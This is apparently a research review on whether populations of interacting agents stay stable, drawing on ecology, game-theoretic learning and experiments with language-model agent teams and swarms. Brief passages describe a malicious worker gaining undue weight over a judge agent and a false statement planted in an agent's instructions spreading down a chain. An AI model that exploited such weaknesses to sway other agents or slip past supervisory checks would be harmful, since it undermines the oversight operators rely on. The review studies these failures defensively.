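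A chain that magnifies deviations can also become unstable if a lower agent influences the first one. Suppose the twelfth agent edits a file that the first one reads. Each time a deviation travels around this loop, it is multiplied by 7.4 times the strength of the new link, so the system becomes unstable if that strength exceeds about 0.13. With 24 agents, a strength of 0.015 is enough. Even a corrective link, which makes the first agent move in the opposite direction to the twelfth, destabilises the 12-agent chain if its strength exceeds about 0.2, because the correction arrives too late.

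### Disturbances that grow before they fade

The last example involved a steady push, but a single disturbance can also grow for a while in a stable system, which is known as transient growth. If we move the top agent of the twelve by 1 and then leave the chain alone, the agents' deviations grow to a total of about 3.7 after 8.4 units of time before they start to fade. If the agents move in rounds, the disturbance reaches the bottom eleven rounds later at 7.4 times its original size and disappears in the next round, even though the chain's spectral radius is 0, the lowest possible value.

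Ecologists call an equilibrium reactive if some small disturbance grows at first, even though it later dies out. Its reactivity is the fastest rate at which a disturbance can initially grow. We can calculate it by replacing the two effects in each pair with their average and taking the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. Thorne's simplest guarantee of stability is based on the same averages, so a system that meets it is stable and has no transient growth.

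Tang and Allesina (2014), in *Reactivity and stability of large ecosystems*, worked out when large random communities become reactive. If the average effect is zero, this happens once

σ√(2*SC*(1 + *r*)) > *d*

They tested the theory on simulated communities of 250 species with 20% of possible links present, generating 1,000 matrices for each setting. For random links with σ = 1, the formulas predict that a community needs self-regulation of 7.1 to be stable and 10 to stop being reactive. The simulated communities became stable and stopped being reactive close to the predicted values. The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, with *C* = 0.1, σ = 0.3 and *d* = 1.

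| Type of link | Largest size without transient growth | Largest stable size |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | about 153 | about 840 |
| Random | about 55 | about 111 |
| Competition and mutualism mixed | about 34 | about 41 |

Exploitation therefore looks less safe than it did when we considered only stability. A community of 500 predators and prey would always recover eventually, but some disturbances would grow before they shrank. Tang and Allesina suggest using reactivity as an early warning, since a community that gradually loses stability becomes reactive first. This would give little notice in the mixed community, where the limits for reactivity and stability are close together.

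In a strict hierarchy, May's limit is the limit for transient growth. Suppose the downward links are random and a share *C* of them exist. Calculating the initial growth rate involves averaging each downward link with the missing upward link, which halves its strength. This also makes the matrix symmetric, which doubles its largest eigenvalue, so the result is again σ√(*SC*). For the hierarchy of 1,000 agents, this quantity is 3 and self-regulation is 1, so the fastest-growing disturbance initially grows at a rate of 2, even though the hierarchy is stable.

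### Layers in food webs

Food webs resemble hierarchies, but predators and prey affect each other. *Trophic coherence determines food-web stability* (Johnson, Domínguez-García and colleagues, 2014) examines whether a food web's stability depends on how neatly its species fall into layers. It places plants at level 1 and every other species one level above the average level of its prey. A web is perfectly coherent if every predator is exactly one level above everything it eats. Incoherence, *q*, is the standard deviation of the difference in level between predator and prey across all links.

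For example, grass, rabbits and foxes that eat only rabbits are at levels 1, 2 and 3, so *q* is 0. If the foxes also eat grass, they drop to level 2.5. The links from grass to rabbits, rabbits to foxes and grass to foxes then span 1, 0.5 and 1.5 levels, and *q* rises to 0.41.

The researchers calculated how much self-regulation each of 46 real food webs would need in order to be stable. The number of species explained almost none of the variation, the number of links per species explained 46%, and incoherence explained 60%. Cannibalism is a form of self-regulation, and once they removed it from the webs, incoherence explained 80%.

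They also proved that a perfectly coherent web with constant link strengths needs only the slightest self-regulation to be stable, however many species it has. In their calculation, a predator harms its prey with strength 1 and benefits with strength 0.2. Choosing suitable units for the populations at each level makes the two effects in every pair equal and opposite, as they were for the opposed pricing agents. This does not work for an omnivore, because no single choice of units suits all its prey.

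Their model even produced webs that became more stable as they grew, provided they were coherent enough and links per species didn't increase too fast. However, the main calculations gave every link the same strength and left out population sizes. When the researchers accounted for both, the benefit of growth shrank or reversed if the upper levels contained more biomass than the lower ones.

The proof also requires one side of each link to gain while the other loses. If both effects have the same sign, even a perfectly coherent network needs substantial self-regulation to be stable. Arranging agents in neat layers of supervisors and workers therefore wouldn't be enough to stabilise them if they endorse one another's claims.

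Anje-Margriet Neutel and colleagues gave each loop a weight, the geometric mean of the absolute strengths of its links. (In the chain of twelve with a reinforcing link back to the top, the loop's weight is the level that self-regulation must exceed.) They found that long loops in soil food webs contained relatively many weak links. A predator that eats from two levels takes most of its food from the lower, more abundant one, so it has only a weak effect on its prey at the upper level. When the researchers shuffled the link strengths, the long loops became heavier and the webs less stable.

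Gaedke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal Shifts in Trophic Interaction Strength Drive Stability of Natural Food Webs*, applied this measure to 59 descriptions of the food web in Lake Constance, covering different seasons over seven years. The weight of the heaviest loop closely tracked the leading eigenvalue (rank correlation 0.78). The heaviest loop had more than three members in only three of the webs. In 32 of the 59 webs, it consisted of algae, tiny flagellates that eat algae, and ciliates that eat both. More algae feed more ciliates, which eat more flagellates, which leaves still more algae.

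Teams of agents can have similar loops. A supervisor that acts on its workers' reports forms one with each worker. If *n* workers each affect the supervisor with strength *a*, and it affects each of them with strength *b*, the two eigenvalues that depend on these links are

λ = −1 ± √(*nab*)

With *a* = *b* = 0.3, the team is stable with eleven workers and unstable with twelve. If the supervisor instead counteracts the workers' reports, *ab* is negative and the team is stable at any size in continuous time. But if agents update in rounds and respond fully each time, this team also becomes unstable at twelve workers. A supervisor that responds only to the average report avoids the problem in both cases, because *a* then falls as workers join.

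### A chain of language-model agents

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) shows that eigenvalues can be misleading for a chain. In its experiment, teams of agents had to update a record correctly twelve times in a row. The record contained a number, a letter and a level from 1 to 9. Each update applied three rules in order, and each rule used the result of the one before. Every agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and saw only the current record and the rules.

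The researchers arranged the agents in three ways and ran each arrangement 100 times. In the chain, one agent made each update and passed the record on. In the star, four agents each proposed an update, and a judge decided the result and could recalculate it. In the mesh, four agents made proposals, read one another's, revised their own and took a majority vote.

Parks and Alharthi predicted which arrangement would magnify errors by adding up the influence agents have on one another along paths of every length, reducing the weight by 10% for each additional step. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is 1 for the chain, which has no loops, and 10 for the star and the mesh, so the chain should have been the most stable.

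| | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue (lower should be better) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Model calls per update | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Total error over twelve updates | 2,094 | 1,184 | 1,241 |
| Change in the final number after an altered input | 238 | 444 | 247 |

The chain's total error was instead 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's. The eigenvalue describes what happens to an existing deviation, but here every agent could add a new error, and the chain had no agent to correct it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions in workflows arranged as a chain, and errors also advanced one agent at a time.

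Parks and Alharthi explain the result with a simple noise model. Each agent adds an independent random error, and the errors partly cancel, so the typical error after *t* updates is √*t* times the typical error after one. Summing these typical errors over *T* updates gives a total proportional to *T*√*T*. Averaging four agents' answers halves the random error at each update, so the chain's total error should be twice that of the other arrangements.

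The observed ratios are fairly close to 2, but the model doesn't describe the experiment very well. The judge and the vote didn't take averages. The model also assumes the rules don't enlarge errors, but one rule sometimes multiplied the number by 1.25, and a small error could change which rule applied.

The ratios may be below 2 because agents running on the same model make similar mistakes, which averaging can't remove. The paper extends the noise model to allow for this. If the errors of any two agents have correlation *c*, the predicted ratio for four agents is √(4/(1 + 3*c*)). A correlation of about 0.09 would give the star's ratio, and about 0.13 would give the mesh's. At a correlation of 0.5, the ratio would be only 1.26.

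Another objection is that all three arrangements were in one sense chains, because the star and the mesh also passed the record from one update to the next. They differed in how many agents worked on each update, and the chain used far fewer model calls. The experiment is therefore better evidence for checking each step than against arranging agents in a line.

The last row of the table shows how much the final number changed when the researchers altered the input by 15. The star was the most sensitive. Another property of the matrix, its condition number, correctly predicted the order of sensitivity of the three arrangements. The condition number compares how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. But a random guess would get the order right one time in six. Parks and Alharthi caution that a rank correlation over three arrangements has essentially no statistical power,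 and that they tested only one model family and one type of task.

### Do supervisors catch errors?

The best-known early evidence for hierarchy comes from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent in a team faulty and measured how far the team's score fell on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Scores fell by 5.5% on average in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams whose members talked to one another as equals, and 23.7% in linear teams. The researchers attributed the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to a higher-level agent that could compare several answers to the same question.

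Only two existing systems represented each structure, and the systems also differed in their prompts and number of agents. Checking messages could also help a linear team recover most of its lost performance without making it hierarchical. A faulty coder lowered one three-agent coding team's score from 76.2 to 43.3, and adding an inspector that reviewed every message raised it to 74.4.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made a more controlled comparison. It tested single agents and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same computing budget. "Error amplification" was 17.2 for separate agents whose answers were simply joined together and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator.

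The figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't show that a coordinator prevents three quarters of failures. By the paper's other measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Average success rates were as follows.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, answers joined together | 37.0% |
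| Central coordinator | 46.3% |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% |
| Coordinator and peer discussion | 45.2% |

Peers that checked one another did about as well as teams with a coordinator, so the separate agents' problem was probably a lack of checking rather than a lack of hierarchy. Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on success once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

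The effect of a coordinator varied greatly between tasks. Adding one raised scores by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question separately, but lowered them by 50% in a planning game where each step depended on the last. Kim and colleagues later added two benchmarks, and a coordinator lowered scores on both, by 3% in software engineering and 19% in command-line work.

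*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical account of these results but doesn't repeat the experiment. It assumes that workers make independent errors and that one uncaught error ruins the final answer. Under these assumptions, a team of *n* workers with no checking fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. If a hub catches three quarters of the errors, this bound falls by a factor of four, which is close to the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4. But Kim and colleagues' main comparison used at most four agents, so the theorem allows at most a fourfold increase and can't account for a factor of 17.2. The theorem and the experiment also concern different quantities, so the similar ratio is weak support for either.

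More capable models may not make better supervisors. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models defer more to earlier agents because those agents write more persuasive justifications. It reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected few errors, while small models stayed more independent. If so, having a supervisor solve the problem before it reads the workers' answers might catch more errors than using a larger model.

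### The price of a hub

A supervisor can correct its workers' errors, but it also passes its own errors to all of them, and averaging more workers' answers doesn't reduce those shared errors. Suppose the supervisor's random error and each worker's independent error have a standard deviation of 1, and every worker also receives half of the supervisor's error. If we average four workers' answers, the supervisor's error and the workers' own errors each contribute 0.25 to the variance of the average. With a hundred workers, their own errors contribute only 0.01, but the supervisor's still contributes 0.25.

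Huang and colleagues' main tests didn't measure this drawback, because the agent that gave the final answer was never faulty. In a smaller coding test, they made agents that assign work faulty instead. One team scored 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. Another scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. These differences are small, but both suggest that faults higher up do more damage.

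A less capable supervisor may do less harm than a faulty or manipulated one. Kim and colleagues tested models from three companies on a web-browsing benchmark and found that, for all three, teams with strong workers and a weak supervisor did better than teams with weak workers and a strong supervisor. An operator might therefore assign the strongest models to the hardest work and protect the supervisor mainly against systematic faults and manipulation.

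A worker can also gain too much influence over the hub. Parks and Alharthi considered a judge that gives one malicious worker more weight than the others. This doesn't change the eigenvalues of their matrix, so an operator who monitored only those would miss the problem. Parks and Alharthi suggest capping each worker's weight.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* describes a way to limit the damage a supervising language model can do in systems that control physical equipment. The model only adjusts goals and limits, a filter checks its instructions, and a faster conventional controller with proven stability runs the equipment. If the controller can tolerate small disturbances, a limited error by the model causes only a limited deviation in the equipment. The paper presents this as a design template, not a theorem, and proofs for actual systems are still mostly missing. In a team of only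 language-model agents, workers could check each instruction against the original task before acting on it, so that each level passes on less of an error than it receives.

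## Do learning agents become less stable as more of them join?

Learners resemble AI agents more closely than the species in May's model do, because AI agents can often change how they treat one another and those species can't. For example, a pricing agent that loses customers may try another price. Its competitors then adjust theirs, and what the first agent learned may no longer hold. When every learner affects every other, learning becomes less likely to settle as more of them join, but the total number need not matter when each learner interacts directly with only a few others.

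### From learning to ecology

One of the simplest ways to learn is to do more of whatever pays better than average. If *x* is the probability of choosing an action, the replicator equation expresses this as

rate of change of *x* = *x* · (payoff of the action − average payoff)

Biologists devised the equation to describe natural selection, with *x* as the share of a population that has some trait. In the 1990s the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a simple kind of reinforcement learning follows the same equation when each learning step is very small.

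The mathematician Josef Hofbauer had already shown how to turn the replicator equation into the Lotka-Volterra equation, by following ratios of probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Suppose a group of learners chooses between two servers that slow down as more of them use it. The first server has a share *x* of the users and a payoff of −*x*, and the second has a payoff of −(1 − *x*). Let *y* be the ratio *x*/(1 − *x*). It grows in proportion to the difference between the payoffs, so

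rate of change of *y* = *y*(1 − 2*x*) = (1 − *x*) · *y*(1 − *y*)

The factor 1 − *x* affects only the speed. The rest is the Lotka-Volterra equation for a single species that settles at an abundance of 1, which here means an even split between the servers. In the same way, a choice among 50 actions becomes a community of 49 species.

The species in this translation are actions, not agents, so May's *S* isn't simply the number of agents. The translation is also exact only if all the agents share one set of probabilities. If each agent learns separately, the equations are similar but not identical, so researchers have had to work out directly how adding agents affects stability.

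### Two players with many options

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) studied two players with 50 moves each and random payoffs for every combination of moves. Each player keeps a score for every move. At each step, the old score shrinks by a fraction α, which measures how fast players forget, and the player adds what the move would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy. The probability of a move is proportional to *e* raised to β times its score, so β measures how strongly players favour moves with high scores. If players forget nothing and learn in small steps, they follow the replicator equation.

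Some pairs of players settled on fixed strategies. Others cycled through strategies or became chaotic, meaning their strategies never repeated and tiny differences at the start led to very different paths. In one chaotic game, a move could be very likely for a while and then drop to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

Players who forgot quickly were more likely to settle. A move that keeps earning 1 builds up a score of 1/α, which is 2 if α is 0.5 but 100 if α is 0.01. Players with long memories therefore develop extreme preferences and are slow to abandon them after the opponent has adapted. When learning steps are small, only the ratio α/β matters for stability.

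Learning settled most easily in games close to zero-sum, where one player gains what the other loses, and least easily when the players' payoffs were unrelated. This matches the ecological result that exploitative links are more stable than random ones. When one player gains at the other's expense, the other has a reason to reverse the gain.

If the chaos has only a few dimensions, a smarter learner could use past play to predict its opponent and do better. Galla and Farmer conjecture that no learning method would help in games with high-dimensional chaos, because predicting the opponent would take an unreasonable amount of data. This is still a guess, since they tested only one family of learning rules.

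### Adding players

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this model to *p* players in a single game, where each player's payoff depends on the combination of everyone's choices. For games with very many actions and unrelated payoffs, they derived that learning settles on a single equilibrium only if

α/β > √(*e*(*p* − 1))

where *e* is about 2.72. The formula measures payoffs in units that don't change as players join. If the others choose at random, the payoffs of a player's different actions have a standard deviation of 1.

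This is very similar to May's limit. The ratio α/β replaces self-regulation, and the other *p* − 1 players replace a species' partners. Shifts in their strategies push a player's payoffs in independent random directions, so the total push again grows with the square root of their number. The extra factor of √*e* appears because players favour their better actions, which makes shifts in their behaviour matter more than if they spread their choices evenly.

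With two players, α/β must exceed 1.65 for learning to settle. With ten it must exceed 4.9, and with a hundred 16.4. A ratio of 5 is enough for at most 10 players, and a ratio of 10 for at most 37. Any given group would settle at some rate of forgetting, but the threshold keeps rising as players join, so no fixed rate works for groups of every size.

Below the threshold, the outcome depends on how the players' payoffs are related. Sanders and colleagues mostly found chaos when payoffs tended to conflict. When payoffs tended to agree, the players still settled, but on one of several equilibria depending on where they started. A group with common goals can therefore fail the condition and still settle, though perhaps not on the equilibrium its operator would prefer.

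Competition also stabilizes large groups less than it stabilizes pairs. Two players in a zero-sum game settle if they forget at all, but play among three or more becomes chaotic over a range of slow forgetting rates. If the payoffs of eleven players always add up to zero, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is only −0.1. The losses that match one player's gain are then spread over ten others, so no single opponent has much reason to counteract that gain.

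The result for large groups rests on theory, since the simulations stopped at five players with four actions each. The number of payoffs grows quickly, and a game with ten players and ten actions each has 100 billion of them. In the simulations, the unstable region grew as the number of players rose from two to five, as predicted. But with five players the theory predicted somewhat more instability than the simulations showed, probably because it assumes infinitely many actions. It also assumes random payoffs, whereas the payoffs of real agents usually have some structure.

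### Learners with a few neighbours

In that model, every new player affects all the others. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (Hussain and Belardinelli, 2024) instead places the players in a network where each has the same number of neighbours. Each player plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs.

These players use Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. Each player keeps a running average of what every action earns, and chooses an action with probability proportional to *e*^(average/*T*), where *T* is the exploration rate. The player almost always takes the action with the highest average when *T* is very low, and chooses almost at random when *T* is very high. When learning steps are small, *T* has exactly the same effect as α/β in the earlier model.

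Hussain and Belardinelli's condition for stability depends on how many neighbours each player has, not on the total number of players. If payoffs are unrelated, the condition is *T* > √(*en*), where *n* is the number of neighbours. Sanders and colleagues' formula is the same, except that it counts all other players instead of neighbours. In a ring, everyone has two neighbours, so *T* must exceed 2.3 whether there are five players or a thousand. In simulations with 50 actions per player, adding players to a ring did not change the exploration needed for stability, while fully connected networks needed more as they grew.

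This condition describes typical random games. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, provide guarantees for particular games. According to one of them, learning always converges to a single equilibrium if every player's exploration rate satisfies

*T* > ½δ*n*

where *n* is now the largest number of neighbours that any player has, and δ measures how far the interests of linked players coincide. To find δ for a pair, we add their two payoff tables, so that each cell contains their joint payoff, and calculate the most that the resulting matrix can stretch a vector. The pair with the highest value determines δ for the network.

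In a matching game, two players each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two actions and nothing otherwise. Their joint payoff is 2 when the actions match and 0 when they don't, so δ is 2 and the condition becomes *T* > *n*. For a ring of any size, the guarantee requires *T* above 2. For a fully connected network of 15 players, it requires *T* above 14, and each added player raises that threshold by 1. The table compares these guarantees with the condition for random games.

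| Players | Matching game, ring | Matching game, fully connected | Random games, ring | Random games, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 15 | 2 | 14 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 49 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 999 | 2.3 | 52.1 |

Payoffs are in different units in the two kinds of game, so only the growth within each column is meaningful. In fully connected networks, the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, while the condition for random games grows with the square root of that number. Gershgorin's theorem and May's limit differ in the same way.

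Hussain and colleagues tested the prediction on a three-action game devised by Lloyd Shapley, which also has a δ of 2 and in which some learners never settle. As they added players, the lowest exploration rate at which learning settled stayed the same in a ring network but rose linearly in a fully connected one.

Zero-sum games between pairs have a δ of 0, so any exploration is enough, however many players there are. This is consistent with the chaos that Sanders and colleagues found in zero-sum games with three or more players, because their games required only the whole group's payoffs to add up to zero, not each pair's.

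A star, in which one central player is linked to all the others, falls between the ring and the fully connected network. If every link carries the same game, another of the guarantees replaces *n* with the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. For a star, this is the square root of the number of outer players, so with 100 of them the guarantee for the matching game requires *T* above 10 instead of 100. In the previous section, the destabilizing effect of the supervisor's links to its workers also grew with the square root of the number of workers.

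These results refine those of Sanders and colleagues more than they refute them. A ring corresponds to the earlier case of a fixed number of partners, and a fully connected network to that of fixed connectance. The effect of adding links also depends on how payoffs combine. Hussain and colleagues add up each player's payoffs from all its neighbours. If they averaged them instead, δ would fall as 1/*n*, and the exploration needed for the guarantee would not rise with *n*, even in a fully connected network.

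### Exploration as self-regulation

It was hard to say earlier what self-regulation corresponds to in AI agents. For these learners, it is exploration. Let *u* be the logarithm of the ratio between a player's probabilities of choosing two actions, so that *u* is zero when the player has no preference. In Q-learning with small steps,

rate of change of *u* = difference in payoff − *Tu*

If the payoffs are equal, a preference fades at rate *T*, just as the deviation of a species left alone fades at rate *d*.

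In the matching game, a neighbour whose preference is *v* makes the favoured action worth about *v*/2 more when players are near an even split. If each player has *n* neighbours and all lean the same way, their shared preference grows at the rate *n*/2 − *T*. They therefore return to an even split if *T* exceeds *n*/2, which is 1 in a ring and 7 in a fully connected network of 15. The guarantee demands twice as much exploration as this. Below *n*/2, small leanings reinforce one another until neighbours mostly choose the same action, so the players don't become chaotic. This instability would be useful to an operator who wanted them to agree on a convention.

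Exploration lowers an agent's payoff because the agent keeps choosing actions it estimates to be worse. Suppose one of two actions has a payoff 1 higher than the other's.

| Exploration rate | Chance of choosing the better action | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.38 |
| 14 | 52% | 0.48 |

At the exploration rate that guarantees convergence for 15 fully connected players, the agent does little better than choosing at random. Exploration does less harm if the neighbours all favour the same action. If each of 14 neighbours made one action worth 1 more, the total difference would be 14 and the agent would choose that action 73% of the time. Exploration does the most harm when the neighbours favour different actions and the total difference is small. It does no harm in games like rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is already to choose each action equally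 often.

Hussain and colleagues give an exact formula for the most that any agent could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Their procedure uses this formula to reduce exploration. It starts with enough exploration for learning to settle, then repeatedly lowers the exploration rate of the agent with the most to gain, and stops when learning no longer settles. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, the procedure generally brought the agents closer to an equilibrium where none could gain by changing its strategy alone. However, one party has to observe all the agents and set their exploration rates, which would be difficult if the agents belong to different owners.

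Language models have a sampling temperature that appears in the same kind of formula as *T*, but it controls the choice of each small piece of text, not the choice between strategies. Raising it might vary an agent's wording without making the agent any more likely to try a different plan.

### When everyone uses the same road

Limiting each agent's neighbours is not always possible. Drivers on a road all slow one another down, and so do programs that share a server. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a large population of drivers who repeatedly choose between two routes, where each route's travel time is proportional to its traffic. After every round, the drivers become more likely to choose the faster route, following a standard learning rule called multiplicative weights.

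Let *b* be the share of drivers on the first route at equilibrium, and let *a* be the total traffic multiplied by a measure of how fast drivers learn. A small deviation from equilibrium is multiplied in each round by

1 − *ab*(1 − *b*)

With an even split, *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.25. At *a* = 4 the multiplier is 0, so the drivers correct a small deviation in one round. At *a* = 6 it is −0.5, so they overshoot but still settle. Above *a* = 8 it is below −1, so each overshoot is larger than the last. At *a* = 12 the population ends up with about 93% of drivers on one route in one round and 93% on the other in the next. The average travel time is then 74% higher than with an even split, and it approaches twice the even-split time as traffic increases further.

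If the routes differ, enough traffic makes the system chaotic. Even then, each route's share of drivers, averaged over time, exactly equals its equilibrium share. An operator who looked only at long-run averages would conclude that traffic was balanced.

The instability arises because all the drivers respond to the same cost difference in the same direction, and more traffic makes that difference larger. In May's model, it comes from random links instead. Doubling the traffic has the same effect as doubling the speed of learning, so drivers could compensate by learning half as fast. Widening the roads in proportion to the traffic would also work, because the costs would then depend only on the share of drivers on each route. But if the learning rate and the roads are fixed, enough traffic will make the system unstable. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021)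 extends the result for unequal routes to a broader family of learning rules.

*Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) proved that large populations can remain chaotic even when agents adjust their learning rates as they go. In the paper's model, agents choose between two routes and compare how well each has performed on average. They learn fast while the routes look similar, to explore, and more slowly when one is clearly better.

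This doesn't rule out every adaptive rule. The agents in this model learn fastest when the routes look balanced, which is when a strong reaction is most likely to overshoot, and their learning rates never fall below a fixed minimum. Also, under the definition used in the proof, a system is chaotic as long as there are infinitely many starting points whose paths keep approaching one another and separating again. Such points can be so rare that a population starting at random would still end up in a regular cycle.

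Another possible remedy, having agents learn at different speeds so that they don't all overshoot together, doesn't always prevent chaos. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) allowed both learning rates and starting strategies to vary. They proved that the population settles if all agents learn slowly enough, and that it becomes chaotic if all learn fast enough and the routes differ. In one simulation, 999 types of agent with learning rates between 6 and 42 still behaved chaotically.

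Their theorems don't cover populations that mix slow and fast learners, but we can use their update rule to work out when an equilibrium is stable. If every type of learner divides its choices between the routes in the same proportion, a small deviation is multiplied by 1 − *ab*(1 − *b*) as before, with *a* now the average learning rate. Suppose half the drivers have a rate of 12 and the other half never change their habits. With an even split, the average is 6 and the multiplier is −0.5, so the population settles, which it would not do if all the drivers were fast learners. Mixing learning rates helps only if it lowers the average. An operator that can't slow down other people's agents could still steady a shared server by making enough of its own agents slow to switch.

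## What happened in experiments that increased the number of language-model agents?

The learners in the previous section follow simple rules, so we can calculate what happens as more of them join. Nobody knows equally simple rules for language-model agents, so researchers have to run groups of different sizes and compare them, which few do. According to City St George's, a university in London, even the safety evaluations that examine groups of agents keep the group size fixed.

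Adding agents usually made it harder for them to finish joint work, but it often made their collective decisions more predictable, which is a different kind of stability.

### Building a game together

In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five of its models and recorded the share of proposed code changes that the agents had merged into the main version by the end. It also measured code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written.

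The share of changes that were merged fell as swarms grew, most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, agents running on these models opened 876 and 980 changes, or about one per agent per hour, but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why size might matter so much. Suppose every agent has one change waiting, and any two changes have a 5% chance of conflicting whatever the swarm's size, as in the earlier case of fixed connectance. A change then has a 63% chance of avoiding conflict with all the others in a swarm of 10, but less than a 2% chance in a swarm of 80.

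Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because they hardly worked together. The median agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so its changes had little to conflict with. In May's terms, these agents had reduced connectance, much as an operator would by dividing them into modules. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share of their changes while also sharing a fair amount of code. The experiment doesn't show how they did so, but they may have made smaller changes or dealt with conflicts sooner.

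Anthropic also tried one version of the instructions that told the agents what kinds of team to form, and another that appointed a "CEO" whose assignments the rest had to follow. Neither made much difference. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that teams with a coordinator did about as well as teams of peers. But the CEO prompt created only a weak hierarchy, since every agent could still work on the same files.

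This experiment measured whether a population can keep completing joint work as it grows, not whether it recovers from a disturbance. Merged changes also weren't necessarily good, and all the swarms produced bad games with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves.

Large swarms did better when their members didn't depend on one another's work. In another test, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate, using 27 million tokens (small pieces of text that models process). Agents working separately on assigned sections of code found 21, using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were in code the separate agents hadn't been assigned, and in the code that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw.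 Anthropic didn't vary the size of this swarm, so we can't tell whether 90 agents would have done as well. But an agent that misses a flaw doesn't disrupt the others' work the way an agent that rewrites a shared file can.

### Discussions among up to eight agents

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* tested smaller groups of one to eight agents, all running on the same model. The agents discussed exam questions for three rounds, speaking in turn and reading everything said so far. The first agent then gave the group's answer. The researchers mainly measured accuracy, but also recorded how much it varied between repeated runs.

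Accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of agents increased. On abstract algebra, groups of Qwen2.5-72B agents scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. Larger groups produce longer conversations, and length alone might confuse a model, so the researchers added neutral filler in this test to keep the total length the same. Accuracy still rose and then fell.

Each percentage comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Differences of four to six answers could easily be due to chance.

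Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had larger drops. Without the filler, its accuracy fell from 52.9% with one agent to 25.5% with eight on abstract algebra, and from 58.8% to 25.5% on formal logic. On philosophy, it fell from 94.1% with one agent to 60.8% with four, then recovered to 74.5% with eight. Smaller models generally did worse with every added agent. It seems fairly clear that adding agents can hurt accuracy, but less clear that accuracy follows a regular curve with a single best number of agents.

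One of the discussions shows how a group can do worse than its members. Three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 solved an equation modulo 5. They correctly accepted 0 and rejected 1. Then one agent tested 2 using a different equation, and nobody noticed. By the last round, the group was discussing the wrong equation and had never checked 3 or 4. It answered that 0 was the only solution, although 4 also solved the original equation. None of the agents returned to the original question, which self-regulation would have required.

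The problem persisted when Llama agents debated in a group chat instead. Their accuracy on abstract algebra reached 75% with four and five agents but dropped to 50% with six.

The evidence that large groups fail consistently, or show "pseudo-stability", is mixed. In formal logic, the standard deviation between runs rose from zero with one agent to 12.7 percentage points with five. But in computer science it was highest with seven agents, and on a test of analogies it fell from 11.1 points with two agents to zero with five. Each figure comes from only three runs, so I wouldn't rely on the exact pattern.

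### Agreement when agents meet in pairs

Unlike exam questions, some decisions have no right answer and only require everyone to choose the same thing. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a two-word version of the naming game described earlier. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. It gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch, but gets no reward for agreement across the whole population.

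Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate agents. The simulated results closely matched those from live models. The study covered four models and eleven pairs of words.

Larger populations were more predictable. In one case, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between two words, yet one of the words won 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and all of them with 1,000. A few early matches can decide the outcome in a small population, but their effects average out in a large one, so a slight bias in how agents respond to past meetings decides it every time. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

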